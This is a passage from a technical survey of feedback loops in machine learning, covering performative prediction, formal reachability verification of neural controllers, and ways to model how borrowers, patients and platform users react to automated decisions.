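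The analyses disagree partly because of what each leaves out. The averaging example contains only sampling error. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two further sources of error, the limits of what a model can represent and the imperfections of training, and both can push the model in the same direction at every retraining. For diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that one approximation, truncation, causes progressive drift by itself. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a 10% share of fresh data was too little to stop the generated distribution from dispersing, though it is enough in the averaging example. The simple calculation therefore looks too optimistic for real generators.

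*ForTIFAI* (2025) counts how many generations of retraining pass before performance falls below a threshold, with new real data and synthetic data added at each generation. This "time to failure" suits testing better than the question of whether collapse is inevitable, because a developer who plans five more generations can use it even if theorists never agree about the long-run outcome.

A lender can't simply copy the remedy. Text written before the first language models is still human-written, however many models come later. But a bank's old data describe how people behaved before its model existed, and its fresh data come from applicants who have already responded to the model. Mixing in old data would weaken the feedback but also pull the predictions towards how people used to behave.

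### Estimating the sensitivity before release

To use the convergence condition as a test, a developer has to know ε before the model has affected anybody. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, work out a sensitivity for a simple lender. Credit scores run from 0 to 1, and getting a loan changes a borrower's chance of repaying by λ. If B is the highest density of applicants at any score, the sensitivity to a change in the approval threshold is at most

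L = λB

L replaces ε because it uses a different measure of distance, the largest change in the probability of any event. If a loan changes the chance of repaying by 10 percentage points and B is 3, L is 0.3. If the change is 40 points, L is 1.2. The bank can get B from its applications, but λ, the effect of its own loans, is much harder to find.

Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest estimating the sensitivity from pilot deployments. In the one-number example, suppose a developer deploys θ = 1 to 400 people and finds an average outcome of 1.95. The estimate of ε is then 0.95, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.1. The predictions will settle at 6.7 if ε is really 0.85, but will never settle if it is 1.05. Deploying to four times as many people would only halve the margin.

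A pilot also tests only some of the possible models. The convergence condition depends on the largest response to a change between any two models, so a pilot can show that ε is too high but can't prove that it is low enough. People may react differently to a small trial than to a system that every bank uses. Old records could supply some evidence, but they come from people who were responding to earlier models.

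*Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) redefines sensitivity as the difference between a model's prediction errors on the distributions induced by two models. A developer can compute this difference but needs data from both distributions, so someone has to deploy both models or predict how the environment would respond to them.

### When the assumptions fail

Many common losses aren't strongly convex. The logistic loss, often used to predict loan default, flattens out in places, and the loss of a neural network has many local minima. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) works around the problem for neural networks by assuming that the data depend on the model's predictions rather than its weights. This assumption is also more realistic, since applicants respond to decisions and never see the weights.

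Developers can make a loss more convex by adding a penalty for large parameters. In the one-number example with ε = 1.1, a penalty of 0.2θ² raises the limit on ε from 1 to 1.2, so the predictions now settle at 10. This is 2 below the actual mean at that point, which is 12, and the squared error is 5.

*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) assumes only a convex loss and allows the environment to respond to the model in any way, including sudden jumps. But the stable solution is a mixture of models, and the system picks one at random before it predicts. A lender might find this hard to defend, because two identical applicants could get different answers.

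A harder assumption to remove is that the data distribution 𝒟(θ) depends only on the model now in use. If the bank returns to an old model, under the theory the old data return too, but in reality Ana's default would stay on her record. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) extends the theory to settings where earlier models still affect the data, but the basic condition does not cover those settings.

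### Guarantees that allow for the shift

Some recent methods try to guarantee a level of performance despite the feedback. Mahrous and Di Pietro use conformal prediction, which gives a set or range of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The usual guarantee assumes that future data resemble the calibration data. Mahrous and Di Pietro instead seek a guarantee that holds at the stable point.

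They prove that no method can guarantee this for every system with L of 1 or more, unless it sometimes gives the useless answer that anything is possible. The proof compares a world where an event is always one percentage point more likely than the model predicts with a world where it is always one point less likely. Retraining leads to a probability of 99% in the first world and 1% in the second. A developer with little data can't tell which world they are in, and however much data they collect, there is another pair of worlds whose difference is too small to detect.

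When L is below 1, the guarantee is possible but requires more data, by a factor of about 1/(1 − L)². That is 4 times as much at L = 0.5 and 100 times as much at L = 0.9. The extra data is needed because feedback magnifies small errors on the way to the stable point. With ε = 0.9 in the one-number example, a starting mean of 1 leads to 10 and a starting mean of 1.01 leads to 10.1, so an error of 0.01 grows to 0.1. In simulations with L between 0 and 0.7, the amount of data needed closely followed the predicted curve.

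Mahrous and Di Pietro also used a public credit dataset to simulate borrowers who adjust their records. As the manipulation grew stronger, the coverage of ranges calibrated on the old data fell well below the 90% target. Retraining and recalibrating on fresh data kept coverage close to 90% but made the ranges much wider. The coverage guarantee is an average over the whole population, so it could hold even if the ranges fail for one group of applicants. It also applies only once the system is close to its stable point.

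*Performative Risk Control* (2025) covers the period before that, by adjusting a decision threshold to keep a chosen risk under a limit throughout retraining. The user has to set a safety parameter higher than the system's sensitivity, so they again need to know the sensitivity in advance. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) likewise assumes that the learner knows what type of shift to expect.

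Drift complicates all of these guarantees because the stable point moves when the economy changes. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore lets the data depend on the date as well as the model, and replaces convergence with regret, a running total of how far the deployed models fall short of a moving target. A lender in a changing economy can try to keep regret low, but cannot expect retraining to settle on one fixed model.

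## How far into the future can formal verification reach?

Convergence theory can show where repeated retraining ends up, but a loop that converges to a good state can still cause harm before it gets there. Engineers can sometimes rule this out with reachability analysis, which computes the states a closed loop can reach from a given set of starting states. Researchers first developed the method for dynamical systems in general and later extended it to machines controlled by neural networks, such as drones and cars, where physics determines the shift function.

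### Pushing a set of states through the loop

A simulation follows one starting state at a time. Reachability analysis follows a whole set at once, such as every position within ten centimetres of a launch pad. Each round has two steps:

1. Bound the network's outputs over the current set of states.
2. Put those states and outputs into the equations of motion, which gives a set containing every possible next state.

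The analysis repeats both steps from the new set until it reaches the horizon. Computing the exact set is intractable for nonlinear systems with a neural controller, according to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025). Most tools therefore compute an over-approximation, which contains every reachable state and possibly some others. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe state, the system is safe up to the horizon. If it does contain one, either the system can reach that state or the over-approximation is too large.

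The set can become too large very quickly. Suppose a system's state is one number, x, the controller outputs u = −0.1x, and the next state is x′ = x + u. Then x′ = 0.9x, so every step shrinks x by a tenth. If x starts anywhere from −1 to 1, u lies between −0.1 and 0.1. An analysis that keeps only these two ranges has to allow for x = 1 together with u = 0.1, although the controller outputs −0.1 when x is 1. Its next set runs from −1.1 to 1.1, while the true one runs from −0.9 to 0.9.

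| Steps | True half-width | Computed half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 2.59 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 6.73 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 117 |

If the specification requires x to stay between −2 and 2, the real system always meets it, but this analysis can prove this for only seven steps.

Keeping track of how u depends on x fixes this. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains a program that bounds a network's output between two straight-line functions of its input instead of two fixed numbers. In the example, both lines are u = −0.1x, so the two terms combine to 0.9x and the error disappears.

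Real networks are not linear, though. Many consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. For inputs from −1 to 1, the lowest straight line above a ReLU is (x + 1)/2, which is too high by 0.5 at x = 0. If the analysis splits the range at zero, the unit is a straight line on each half, so the error disappears. Tools therefore split a set into smaller boxes when the first answer is inconclusive. The number of boxes grows quickly, since halving the range of each of 12 state variables gives 4,096.

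### Several steps at once

Error also enters between steps. Suppose a state has two coordinates, and each step rotates it by 45 degrees about the origin. The starting set is an upright square with half-width 1. After one step the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it has half-width 1.41. A step-by-step (concrete) analysis keeps only that box and rotates all of it in the next step. After eight steps its box has half-width 16, although the true square has made a full turn back to its starting position.

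A symbolic analysis treats several steps as one formula. For eight turns of 45 degrees, that formula returns every point to its starting position, so the answer is exact. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) describes a choice between running a one-step calculation T times and running a single calculation on a formula that contains T copies of the system. The longer formula gives tighter bounds but takes more computation.

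Nath and colleagues encode a robot's entire run in one formula. They wanted guarantees for motion planners with millions of parameters, but verification tools can handle only a few hundred neurons. They therefore have the planner produce a fixed path in advance, and a separate controller of at most 100 neurons keeps the robot close to it. The proof covers only the controller, on paths of up to hundreds of steps. In use, the robot chooses from a library of verified paths. The method reaches this long horizon partly by giving up the ability to plan new paths while the robot is running.

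### What the tools can verify

ARCH-COMP is a yearly "friendly competition" in verification, with a category for neural networks in a closed loop. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) gives results for five tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV. The first four were run again on the same 12 benchmarks a year later, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results. In the table, "verified" means that at least one tool proved the specification in 2026, and "decisions" is the number of times the network acts.

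| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon | Decisions | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 50 | Verified |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | Up to 20 s | Up to 20 | Verified |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 10 s | 50 | Verified |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 4 | 10 s | 10 | Depends on the climb rate and the pilot |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | 20 | Verified |
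| Double pendulum | 4 | Up to 1 s | 20 | One controller verified, the other unsafe |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | 20 | Unsafe |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | 30 | Verified |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 50 | Verified |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | Undecided |
| Robot navigation | 4 | 6 s | 30 | Verified |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s | 500 | Verified for a smaller starting set |

The tools differ a lot on the harder problems. CORA verified the quadrotor in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove the same property only after its operators shrank each starting range to a hundredth of its width. When a tool fails, its result is usually "unknown", because its over-approximation is too loose to show whether the property holds.

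On the docking problem, simulated runs look stable, but CORA's computed set "explodes over time", much as in the interval example. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety condition, which is nonlinear and the only one of its kind in the competition. JuliaReach can prove the condition if the spacecraft's range of starting speeds is halved. For the pole on a cart, the suspected cause of difficulty is that the network makes 500 decisions, each of which can add error. CORA succeeded by shrinking every starting range to 40% of its length, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

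Training can make a controller easier to verify. CORA took 2.3 seconds to verify the navigation network trained on sets of states and 412 seconds to verify the one trained conventionally on single points. Chaudhury and colleagues found a similar effect when they penalized loose bounds during training. Two of their controllers drove a vehicle almost identically, but the computed sets were much tighter for the one trained with the larger penalty.

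The verified, unsafe and undecided cases stayed essentially the same between the two years, although JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. No controller has more than a thousand neurons.

These horizons are less discouraging for a bank, because fifty decisions, which take a quadrotor five seconds, would cover more than four years at a lender that adjusts its policy monthly. But the second step requires equations like the quadrotor's equations of motion, and the lender has none that describe how borrowers respond to its policy.

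In the aircraft benchmark, a network advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot chooses how hard to accelerate. Whether the system is safe can depend heavily on that choice. The specification requires safety for every permitted choice. Some tools could not handle this, so the organizers allowed two simpler pilots, one who always picks the middle acceleration and one who always picks the worst. With the same network and a starting climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the system safe with the middle pilot and unsafe with the worst-case pilot.

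### Working from both ends

One way to limit accumulated error is to analyse fewer steps at a stretch. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines the usual forward analysis with a backward one, which starts from a target and computes the states that lead to it. The backward analysis over-approximates when the target is unsafe, because it must include every state that might lead there, and under-approximates when the target is the goal, because it must include only states that are certain to reach it.

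If the forward set after ten steps lies inside the set of states that are certain to reach the goal in ten more, the two results together prove that the system reaches the goal in twenty steps, and neither calculation accumulates more than ten steps of error. Akinwande and colleagues report that their backward methods significantly outperform earlier ones and that combining forward and backward analysis improves on existing reachability analysis. The method still needs known equations, a limited disturbance and a fixed number of steps.

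Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, allow the machine's equations to be a neural network trained to imitate it. They can compute the resulting reachable sets exactly, but the amount of computation can grow quickly because each undecided ReLU may be on or off, and 30 of them allow about a billion combinations. The user can therefore limit how many units the method treats exactly, and it approximates the rest. Even an exact result is accurate for the machine only to the extent that the network imitates it accurately, which the proof doesn't measure.

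### Guarantees without a time limit

Some proofs cover every future step. They use an invariant, which is a set of states that the system can never leave once inside it. In the interval example, one step takes every x between −1 and 1 to a value between −0.9 and 0.9. Since that value is still inside the original interval, the same reasoning applies to every later step, and calculating one step is enough to prove that x never leaves the interval. The calculated bounds still have to be tight, because the careless analysis, which gives −1.1 to 1.1, would miss this invariant.

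Chaudhury and colleagues trained a controller to create an invariant near its goal. They computed the reachable sets for a simulated vehicle step by step and found that the set for step 23 lay inside the set for step 22. Since they calculated the later set from the earlier one alone, the vehicle can never leave the set for step 22 once it is there. This doesn't guarantee that the vehicle stays at the goal, because this invariant is about 5.5 units long and the goal region is one unit wide.

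A barrier certificate describes such a set with a function B. If f(x) is the state that follows x, B has to satisfy three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- B(f(x)) ≤ B(x) for every state.

B starts at or below zero and never rises, so the system can't reach a state where B is positive. In the interval example, where every x beyond ±2 is unsafe, B(x) = x² − 1 works. It is at most zero on the starting set and at least 3 in the unsafe region, and each step changes it to 0.81x² − 1, which is never larger.

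A Lyapunov function is a closely related tool for proving that a system settles at a chosen point. The function is zero at that point, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. Li and colleagues show how their program can check conditions like these over a whole region, even when the controller and the function are both neural networks. Finding a suitable function is harder, and Akinwande and colleagues call it "often challenging in practice".

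### What an unlimited guarantee assumes

"Forever" in these proofs means for as long as the controller stays fixed, the equations stay true, and outside disturbances stay within a known limit. A lending example shows what happens when they don't. Let g be the gap between two groups' approval rates, in percentage points. The bank's policy closes a tenth of the gap each month, and everything else together moves it by at most w points:

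g′ = 0.9g + (something between −w and w)

If w is 0.5, a gap that starts at 5 points or less never exceeds 5 points, because 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 = 5.

The bank then retrains its model, and the new one closes only a twentieth of the gap each month. The old proof doesn't cover the new model, with which a gap of 5 points can rise to 5.25 in one month and eventually approach 10.

In principle, the bank could include retraining in the equations by making the model's weights part of the state and the training procedure part of the shift function. Even with a simple lending model of 20 weights, the system would then have more state variables than any ARCH-COMP benchmark, not counting the variables that describe applicants. The equations would also need to describe the data that each version of the model produces.

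People can invalidate the proof even if the bank never retrains the model. Suppose brokers work out what the model rewards and coach applicants from one group, which raises w from 0.5 to 0.8. The gap can then approach 8 points. The bank could not have measured this effect before launch, because nobody coaches applicants for a model that isn't in use yet. It could assume a much larger w to be safe, but the guarantee would then be too weak to be much use. With w = 3, the bank can guarantee only that the gap stays below 30 points.

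For machines, this limit is usually easier to justify. The unicycle benchmark allows a disturbance of at most 0.0001. Nath and colleagues assume the limit is known in advance, but add that engineers can estimate it from data. An estimate from past data is reasonable for wind, because wind doesn't change in response to the controller.

### How wrong may the environment model be?

Since the assumptions will be somewhat wrong, it helps to know how wrong they can be before the guarantee fails. In the lending example, the threshold is w = 0.5. *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems* (2020), by Changjian Zhang, David Garlan and Eunsuk Kang, generalises this idea. It defines a system's robustness as the largest set of deviations in the environment's behaviour under which the system still guarantees a chosen property. Their method computes this set from descriptions of the system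 and its expected environment. In one of their cases, a radiation-therapy machine, a deviation is an operator pressing keys in an unexpected order.

The definition suits the problem of feedback loops well, and Kang later co-wrote the 2023 position paper on that problem with Biswas and She. It gives a developer a list of behaviours that would invalidate the proof, which is more useful than a general warning that the model may be wrong. But the method needs a formal description of the environment that lists the actions people can take. A new way of gaming a credit score that the description cannot express would be in neither the computed set nor its complement.

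*Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024), by Changjian Zhang, Parv Kapoor and colleagues, applies a similar idea to learned controllers. It uses simulation to search for small changes in the system's parameters that make the controller violate its specification. Any such change gives an upper limit on the controller's tolerance, but the search can miss some, so failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

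Both approaches treat deviations as external to the system. In a closed loop, the system can also cause them, and they can grow while it is in use. A tolerance of 0.5 points a month is reassuring if applicants' behaviour varies by 0.2 points around a steady average, but less so if their response starts at 0.2 points and rises by 0.05 every month, because it will exceed the tolerance in the eighth month.

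### Verifying against a model of the world

In *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry list environment modelling among the field's main challenges. Developers may not know all the relevant variables, let alone how they behave, and people are especially hard to model. The traditional solution is to assume the environment can do anything that isn't explicitly excluded. Seshia and colleagues warn that for systems such as self-driving cars, this would produce too many false alarms about situations that would never occur. The 30-point guarantee has the same weakness.

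They suggest using probabilities and data to build more realistic models. They also propose working backwards from the proof to find assumptions about the environment that are sufficient for safety, then checking those assumptions while the system runs. The developer then knows which assumptions to watch, though they may still turn out to be false. A lender following this advice would track w every month.

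*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, makes a more ambitious proposal. Its co-authors include Seshia and Clark Barrett, who also worked on FABRIC. The paper proposes that AI systems come with a world model (another name for an environment model), which describes mathematically how the system affects the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that others can check. The proof may establish a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

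Andrew Dickson argues against strong versions of this idea in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He says that proofs apply to symbols, not the physical world, and that the AI threats people worry about most involve systems too complex to model well enough. Even with perfect equations, somebody would have to measure the starting conditions in enormous detail. Krentsel and colleagues' point that nobody can certify a model of an open world as complete supports his argument.

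Dalrymple and colleagues allow a world model to include a range of values without assigning odds to them, as the lending example does for w. A proof can hold for every value in the range, so the model doesn't have to predict perfectly. Ranges don't resolve the worry about missing variables, though, and wide ones again lead to guarantees that are true but useless.

Supporters also propose falling back to a simpler, trusted controller when observations contradict the model. That could work for a machine that can stop safely. But a bank might need a year of defaults to gather enough evidence against its model, and switching models then would not repair borrowers' credit records.

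The best-known programme based on these ideas is Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple developed at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funding body that backed it with £59 million. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that uses world models and proofs to check the actions of other AI systems. The programme also funded work on applications, which were intended to include electricity grids. Grids are a sensible starting point because engineers already have good equations for how power flows through them, although they would still have to model how customers behave.

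## How can the environment's reaction be put into a model?

Modelers have to write rules for how borrowers or patients respond to a decision, or train a program on records of their past behavior, because no law of physics describes these responses. The available methods need different data, and each leaves out some kinds of feedback.

### Writing the shift function by hand

A shift function for lending needs very little code. One simulation starts from a FICO dataset, which represents everybody who might apply for a loan. Each step simulates one round of lending, and the next step starts from the changed scores. The modeller has to specify who applies, how far scores move and how much those movements vary. This information can come from policy makers and other experts, or from historical lending records.

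The form of the rule matters too. Suppose 90% of borrowers repay and gain 20 points, and 10% default and lose 40. It is safer to draw whether each borrower repays, and then apply the gain or the penalty, than to draw the change from a bell curve with the same average (a gain of 14 points) and standard deviation (18 points). A borrower with 635 points has a one in ten chance of falling below a threshold of 600 after a loan, but the bell curve would put that chance at about one in 300.

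A model like this shows the feature loop, in which a decision changes a person's record. The modeller has to add one rule to show a loan making somebody richer or poorer, and another to show discouraged people no longer applying.

### The opioid loop, from words to numbers

System dynamics, a method that Jay Forrester developed at MIT in the 1950s, often starts with a drawing called a causal loop diagram. Arrows connect the quantities. An arrow has a plus sign if the two quantities move in the same direction and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. The opioid loop that Biswas and colleagues describe has four arrows:

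- Less medicine leads to more pain (minus).
- More pain leads the patient to visit more doctors (plus).
- More doctors visited leads to a higher risk score (plus).
- A higher risk score leads to less medicine (minus).

A loop with an even number of minus signs is reinforcing, and one with an odd number is balancing. This loop has two, so it is reinforcing.

Drawing the diagram takes no data, so patients, doctors and pharmacists can do it together. In community-based system dynamics, people who live with a problem map its causes in facilitated workshops. Biswas and colleagues suggest starting with this method when working out the requirements for a system with feedback. A patient there might point out that some people in pain stop seeing doctors altogether. This would add a balancing loop, because fewer visits would lower the score. The diagram can't show which loop is stronger or how quickly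 each one acts.

A stock-and-flow model adds these numbers. A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down, like the water in a bath, and flows are what fill and drain it. In the opioid example, the stock can be the patient's risk score, s. New visits raise it, and it falls as old visits drop out of the record. With invented numbers, one month could look like this:

1. The doctor withholds a share u of the dose the patient needs: u = (s − 200)/1000.
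2. The patient makes v extra visits to other doctors: v = hu.
3. The score changes to s′ = s + 20v − 0.1(s − 300).

The number h measures how strongly patients react. At a score of 300, the doctor withholds 10% of the dose. If h is 4, the patient makes 0.4 extra visits on average and the score rises to 308. Over the following years it approaches 700, where the doctor withholds half the dose. If h is 6, the score rises to 312 in the first month, only slightly more, but it does not level off and reaches the maximum of 999 in month 40.

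Each line contains choices that the modeller could have made differently:

- The first line has the doctor respond to every extra point. A real doctor might ignore the score until it passes some threshold, and She and colleagues model the doctor this way. It also assumes that the patient really needs the withheld medicine, which may be false for someone who is becoming addicted.
- The second line leaves out pain as a separate quantity and turns missing medicine directly into visits, without delay. It also gives every patient the same h and lets nobody give up.
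- In the third line, a tenth of the excess over 300 disappears each month. If visits stayed on the record for ever, this term would vanish and the score would climb to the maximum for any positive h.

She and her colleagues use a shorter rule for the same problem. They start from MIMIC-IV, a public dataset of hospital records, and have patients with higher risk scores make more hospital visits.

### Varying the numbers nobody knows

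The modeller can work out which values of h let the score settle, instead of guessing h. In this example, the score settles if 0.02h is smaller than the share of the excess that disappears each month, so h has to be below 5 if that share is 10%, and below 2.5 if it is 5%. If a survey of patients suggests that h is between 1 and 2, the score settles at both shares. If it suggests a value between 4 and 6, the developers have a good reason to pay for a better survey.

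Larger models rarely have such a formula, so She and colleagues run the simulation with many combinations of values. For predictive policing, they try five rates at which police discover incidents in the predicted hotspots (80% to 100%), seven rates for other places (20% to 50%) and three sizes for the area that a hotspot affects, which gives 105 combinations. The program repeats each one with new random draws until it has a fairly precise average. It then fits a regression, a formula that estimates how much each setting, and each pair of settings, contributes to the unfairness that develops.

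The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of settings. Ten settings with two values each give 1,024, but She and colleagues note that a well-chosen set of 12 can still include every pair of values. Software testers call such a set a covering array. With so few runs, the analysis may miss an effect that occurs only when three settings have particular values at once.

A setting can also switch between whole rules. In the opioid model, for example, it could determine whether patients look for another doctor or give up. Developers would then find out whether the difference matters before trying to learn which rule is correct. They still can't model a reaction that nobody has thought of.

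### Simulating people one by one

An agent-based model gives each simulated person, or agent, their own data and rules. A stock-and-flow model usually tracks totals or averages, so it can hide differences in how people react.

Agents can, for example, change their own records to get a better decision. Suppose a loan is worth slightly more than $100 to an applicant, who can raise their credit score with a trick that costs $4 per point and doesn't make them more likely to repay. With a threshold of 600, everyone who starts with 575 to 599 points will pay for the trick and get a loan. The bank then sees more defaults among people with exactly 600 points and raises its threshold to 625. It is now lending to the people it originally wanted, those who started with at least 600 points. But applicants who started with 600 to 624 points now have to pay up to $100 for the trick to get a loan they used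 to get without it.

The modeller could also simulate applicants learning the trick from people they know, and then see which groups learn it late and lose loans to the others. This requires data on how much money or effort the trick takes and on who talks to whom, which a bank is unlikely to have.

*Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2022) uses agents to compare the strategies a site's operator might follow over time. Each agent's rules need some justification, but *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) argues that modelling users realistically is at least as hard as building a good recommender. It proposes simulating deliberately extreme users instead, to find the range of behaviour a recommender can produce. A lender could do the same with applicants who default on every loan, or who fake whatever the model rewards. Such a test can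 reveal a weakness but doesn't show how often it will matter.

### Assumed users and learned users

RecSim, a simulation platform from Google, provides ready-made parts for modelling recommendation. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes three of them: a user model, an item model and a choice model. The program draws users and items from distributions the modeller chooses, and the recommender can see only some of their features. At each step, the recommender offers a short list of items, called a slate, and the choice model determines how the user responds. The modeller can also make the user's interests change before the next slate.

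Platforms like RecSim let developers test recommenders based on reinforcement learning without expensive trials on real people, but the distributions they assume may be wrong. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* criticises RecSim's user and item models as too simple and says the distributions are hard to get right without enough data.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed learning users' reactions from a site's logs, which have to show both what the site offered and what each user chose. A list of numbers u represents the user's current preferences, and another list x represents an item. The item's value to the user is uᵀx, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results.

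A neural network takes in a user's past slates and choices and estimates the odds of different preferences at the next step. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers assume a rule that converts them into choices:

P(the user chooses x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × exp(βuᵀx)

The network is then trained by comparing the predicted choices with the real ones. β measures how predictable the user is. If a slate contains equal amounts of two items, worth 1 and 0 to the user, a user with β = 1 picks the better item 73% of the time, and a user with β = 4 picks it 98% of the time.

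After training, the developer can simulate users of a recommender that the site has never released:

1. The network estimates the user's preferences from the history so far.
2. The new recommender offers a slate.
3. The program draws a choice using the assumed rule.
4. It adds the slate and the choice to the history and returns to the first step.

The network learns how preferences change from the logs, so the modeller doesn't have to write a rule for it. But the new recommender may produce histories unlike any in the training data. Carroll and colleagues hope that real logs will be varied enough, since sites usually have data from many earlier recommenders.

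To separate induced shift from other changes, they also simulate a recommender that fills each slate with random items, which approximates having no recommender. Performative prediction has no such comparison. They then value the items a user chose in two ways, by the preferences the new recommender produced and by those the user would have had with random slates. If the items are worth 7 by the first measure and 1 by the second, the distance between the two sets of preferences is 6. A large distance calls for investigation but doesn't prove harm. Random slates aren't neutral, because if a site carries mostly one kind of content, they will mostly show that kind.

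Carroll and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each. They simulated the users because researchers can check predicted choices on a real site, but not the preferences behind them. They also made users more predictable when those users had certain preferences, which gave a recommender an incentive to steer users toward those preferences. The method models each user separately, so it can't show how friends influence one another.

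### People simulated by language models

A language model can also simulate a user. The modeller gives it a description of a person, a record of what has happened so far and the current page, then asks what the person does next. The answer depends on this input and on the model's training text, so the modeller doesn't have to list the possible reactions.

Such an agent needs a version of the website it can read, so the simulator in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) turns each page of recommendations into text, with a title and description for every item. If the agent clicks on an item, the next page gives more detail about it. The simulator covers films, games, books and a shopping site. The recommender is a separate module, so developers can run the same agents with a recommender that picks items at random, one that picks the most popular items, or one that uses a neural network.

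*PsyBer-Agent* (2026) presents a "psychology-driven" user agent and a test site called WebSim. WebSim shows items in a grid and counts each item's appearances and clicks. It stores the recent history of interactions for each session, so an agent would need a longer memory of its own to simulate a change in taste over several months.

For a lender, the modeller could ask a language model to act as Bruno after his refusal. It might answer that he would ask his sister to co-sign his next application, a reaction that a hand-written shift function could easily leave out. Language models are more useful for listing possible reactions than for estimating how common they are, because getting this answer in 30 out of 100 runs doesn't mean that 30% of refused applicants would do the same. The modeller can add the new reactions to a simpler model and vary their frequency.

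### Bots on a company's real code

Every model so far has simplified the software as well as the people. In *WES*, Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues (2020) describe WW, a Facebook simulation that instead runs bots on the platform's real code, which has hundreds of millions of lines. When one bot sends another a friend request, the request goes through the same back-end programs as a real one. The researchers call this approach web-enabled simulation.

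At each step, the program moves a simulated clock forward, carries out the next bot's action and records what happened. Some bots follow simple rules and others learn from rewards. To study scams, for example, the engineers reward a scammer bot for finding suitable victims, while rule-based bots play the victims. A software layer called the mechanism sits between the bots and the platform and controls what each bot can see and do. Engineers can try out a new restriction by changing the mechanism without changing the platform's code. A search program can also look for restrictions that hide likely victims from scammers without getting in the way of ordinary users. This can work even if Facebook can't tell who the scammers are.

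Running bots on a live platform could harm real users, so Ahlgren and colleagues describe several safeguards:

- Privacy rules and the mechanism keep the bots away from real users.
- Bots that only read may use real data, because they can't change anything.
- Bots that act can work on large artificial friendship networks.
- The platform separates the bots' activity from its statistics on real users.
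- The engineers also have to prevent the bots from crashing the platform or using too much computing power.

Ahlgren and colleagues distinguish platform realism, which the real code provides, from end-user realism, which requires bots to behave like real people and which they don't always need. They found some faults in Facebook's Messenger just by having bots message one another and watching for a drop in the number of messages sent. A test involving scams needs bots that behave much more like real people. Using the real code also limits the simulation's time horizon, because the simulation can't run faster than the platform allows. Speeding up the bots may cause errors that depend on the exact order of events and would not occur at normal speed.

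The approach suits Facebook because the company's own software controls who can see, find and contact whom. A bank could send simulated applicants through its real loan software, but it would still have to model the credit bureau, employers and other lenders.

Meta's *A Facebook-scale simulator to detect harmful behaviors* (July 2020) said the project was at a research-only stage. *Testing Web Enabled Simulation at Scale Using Metamorphic Testing* (Harman, Ahlgren and colleagues, 2021) reported that Facebook had deployed a system to test the simulation itself.

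Simulations are difficult to test because nobody knows the correct output. For example, no engineer can say how many victims a simulated scammer should find in a month. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by comparing runs. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, and checks whether it does. In a lending simulation, swapping the two groups' labels should swap their results, and setting every score change to zero should leave all scores unchanged.

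Feedback makes such relations easy to get wrong. For example, a larger penalty for default can leave a defaulter with a higher score. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with at least 600 points, refusals don't change the score, and a borrower with 610 points defaults on every loan. With a penalty of 10 points, the borrower falls to 600, gets another loan and ends at 590. With a penalty of 11, the borrower falls to 599 and stays there, because the bank refuses the next application. A tester who expected the larger penalty to produce the lower score would report an error in a program that works correctly.

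Harman and colleagues used more than 40 metamorphic tests, and a useful subset gave results within 20 minutes. About half of the tests on the online version were flaky, meaning their results could vary when nothing relevant had changed. An offline version removed this problem. Tuli (2023) describes a later tool that learns the tests' expected results from real Facebook and Instagram traffic. Raunak and Olsen (2021) argue that metamorphic testing can help check both whether a simulation program does what its author intended and whether it represents the real world accurately.

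### The approaches compared

| Approach | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written shift function | Data on the starting population and an estimate of each response | Reactions that the author left out |
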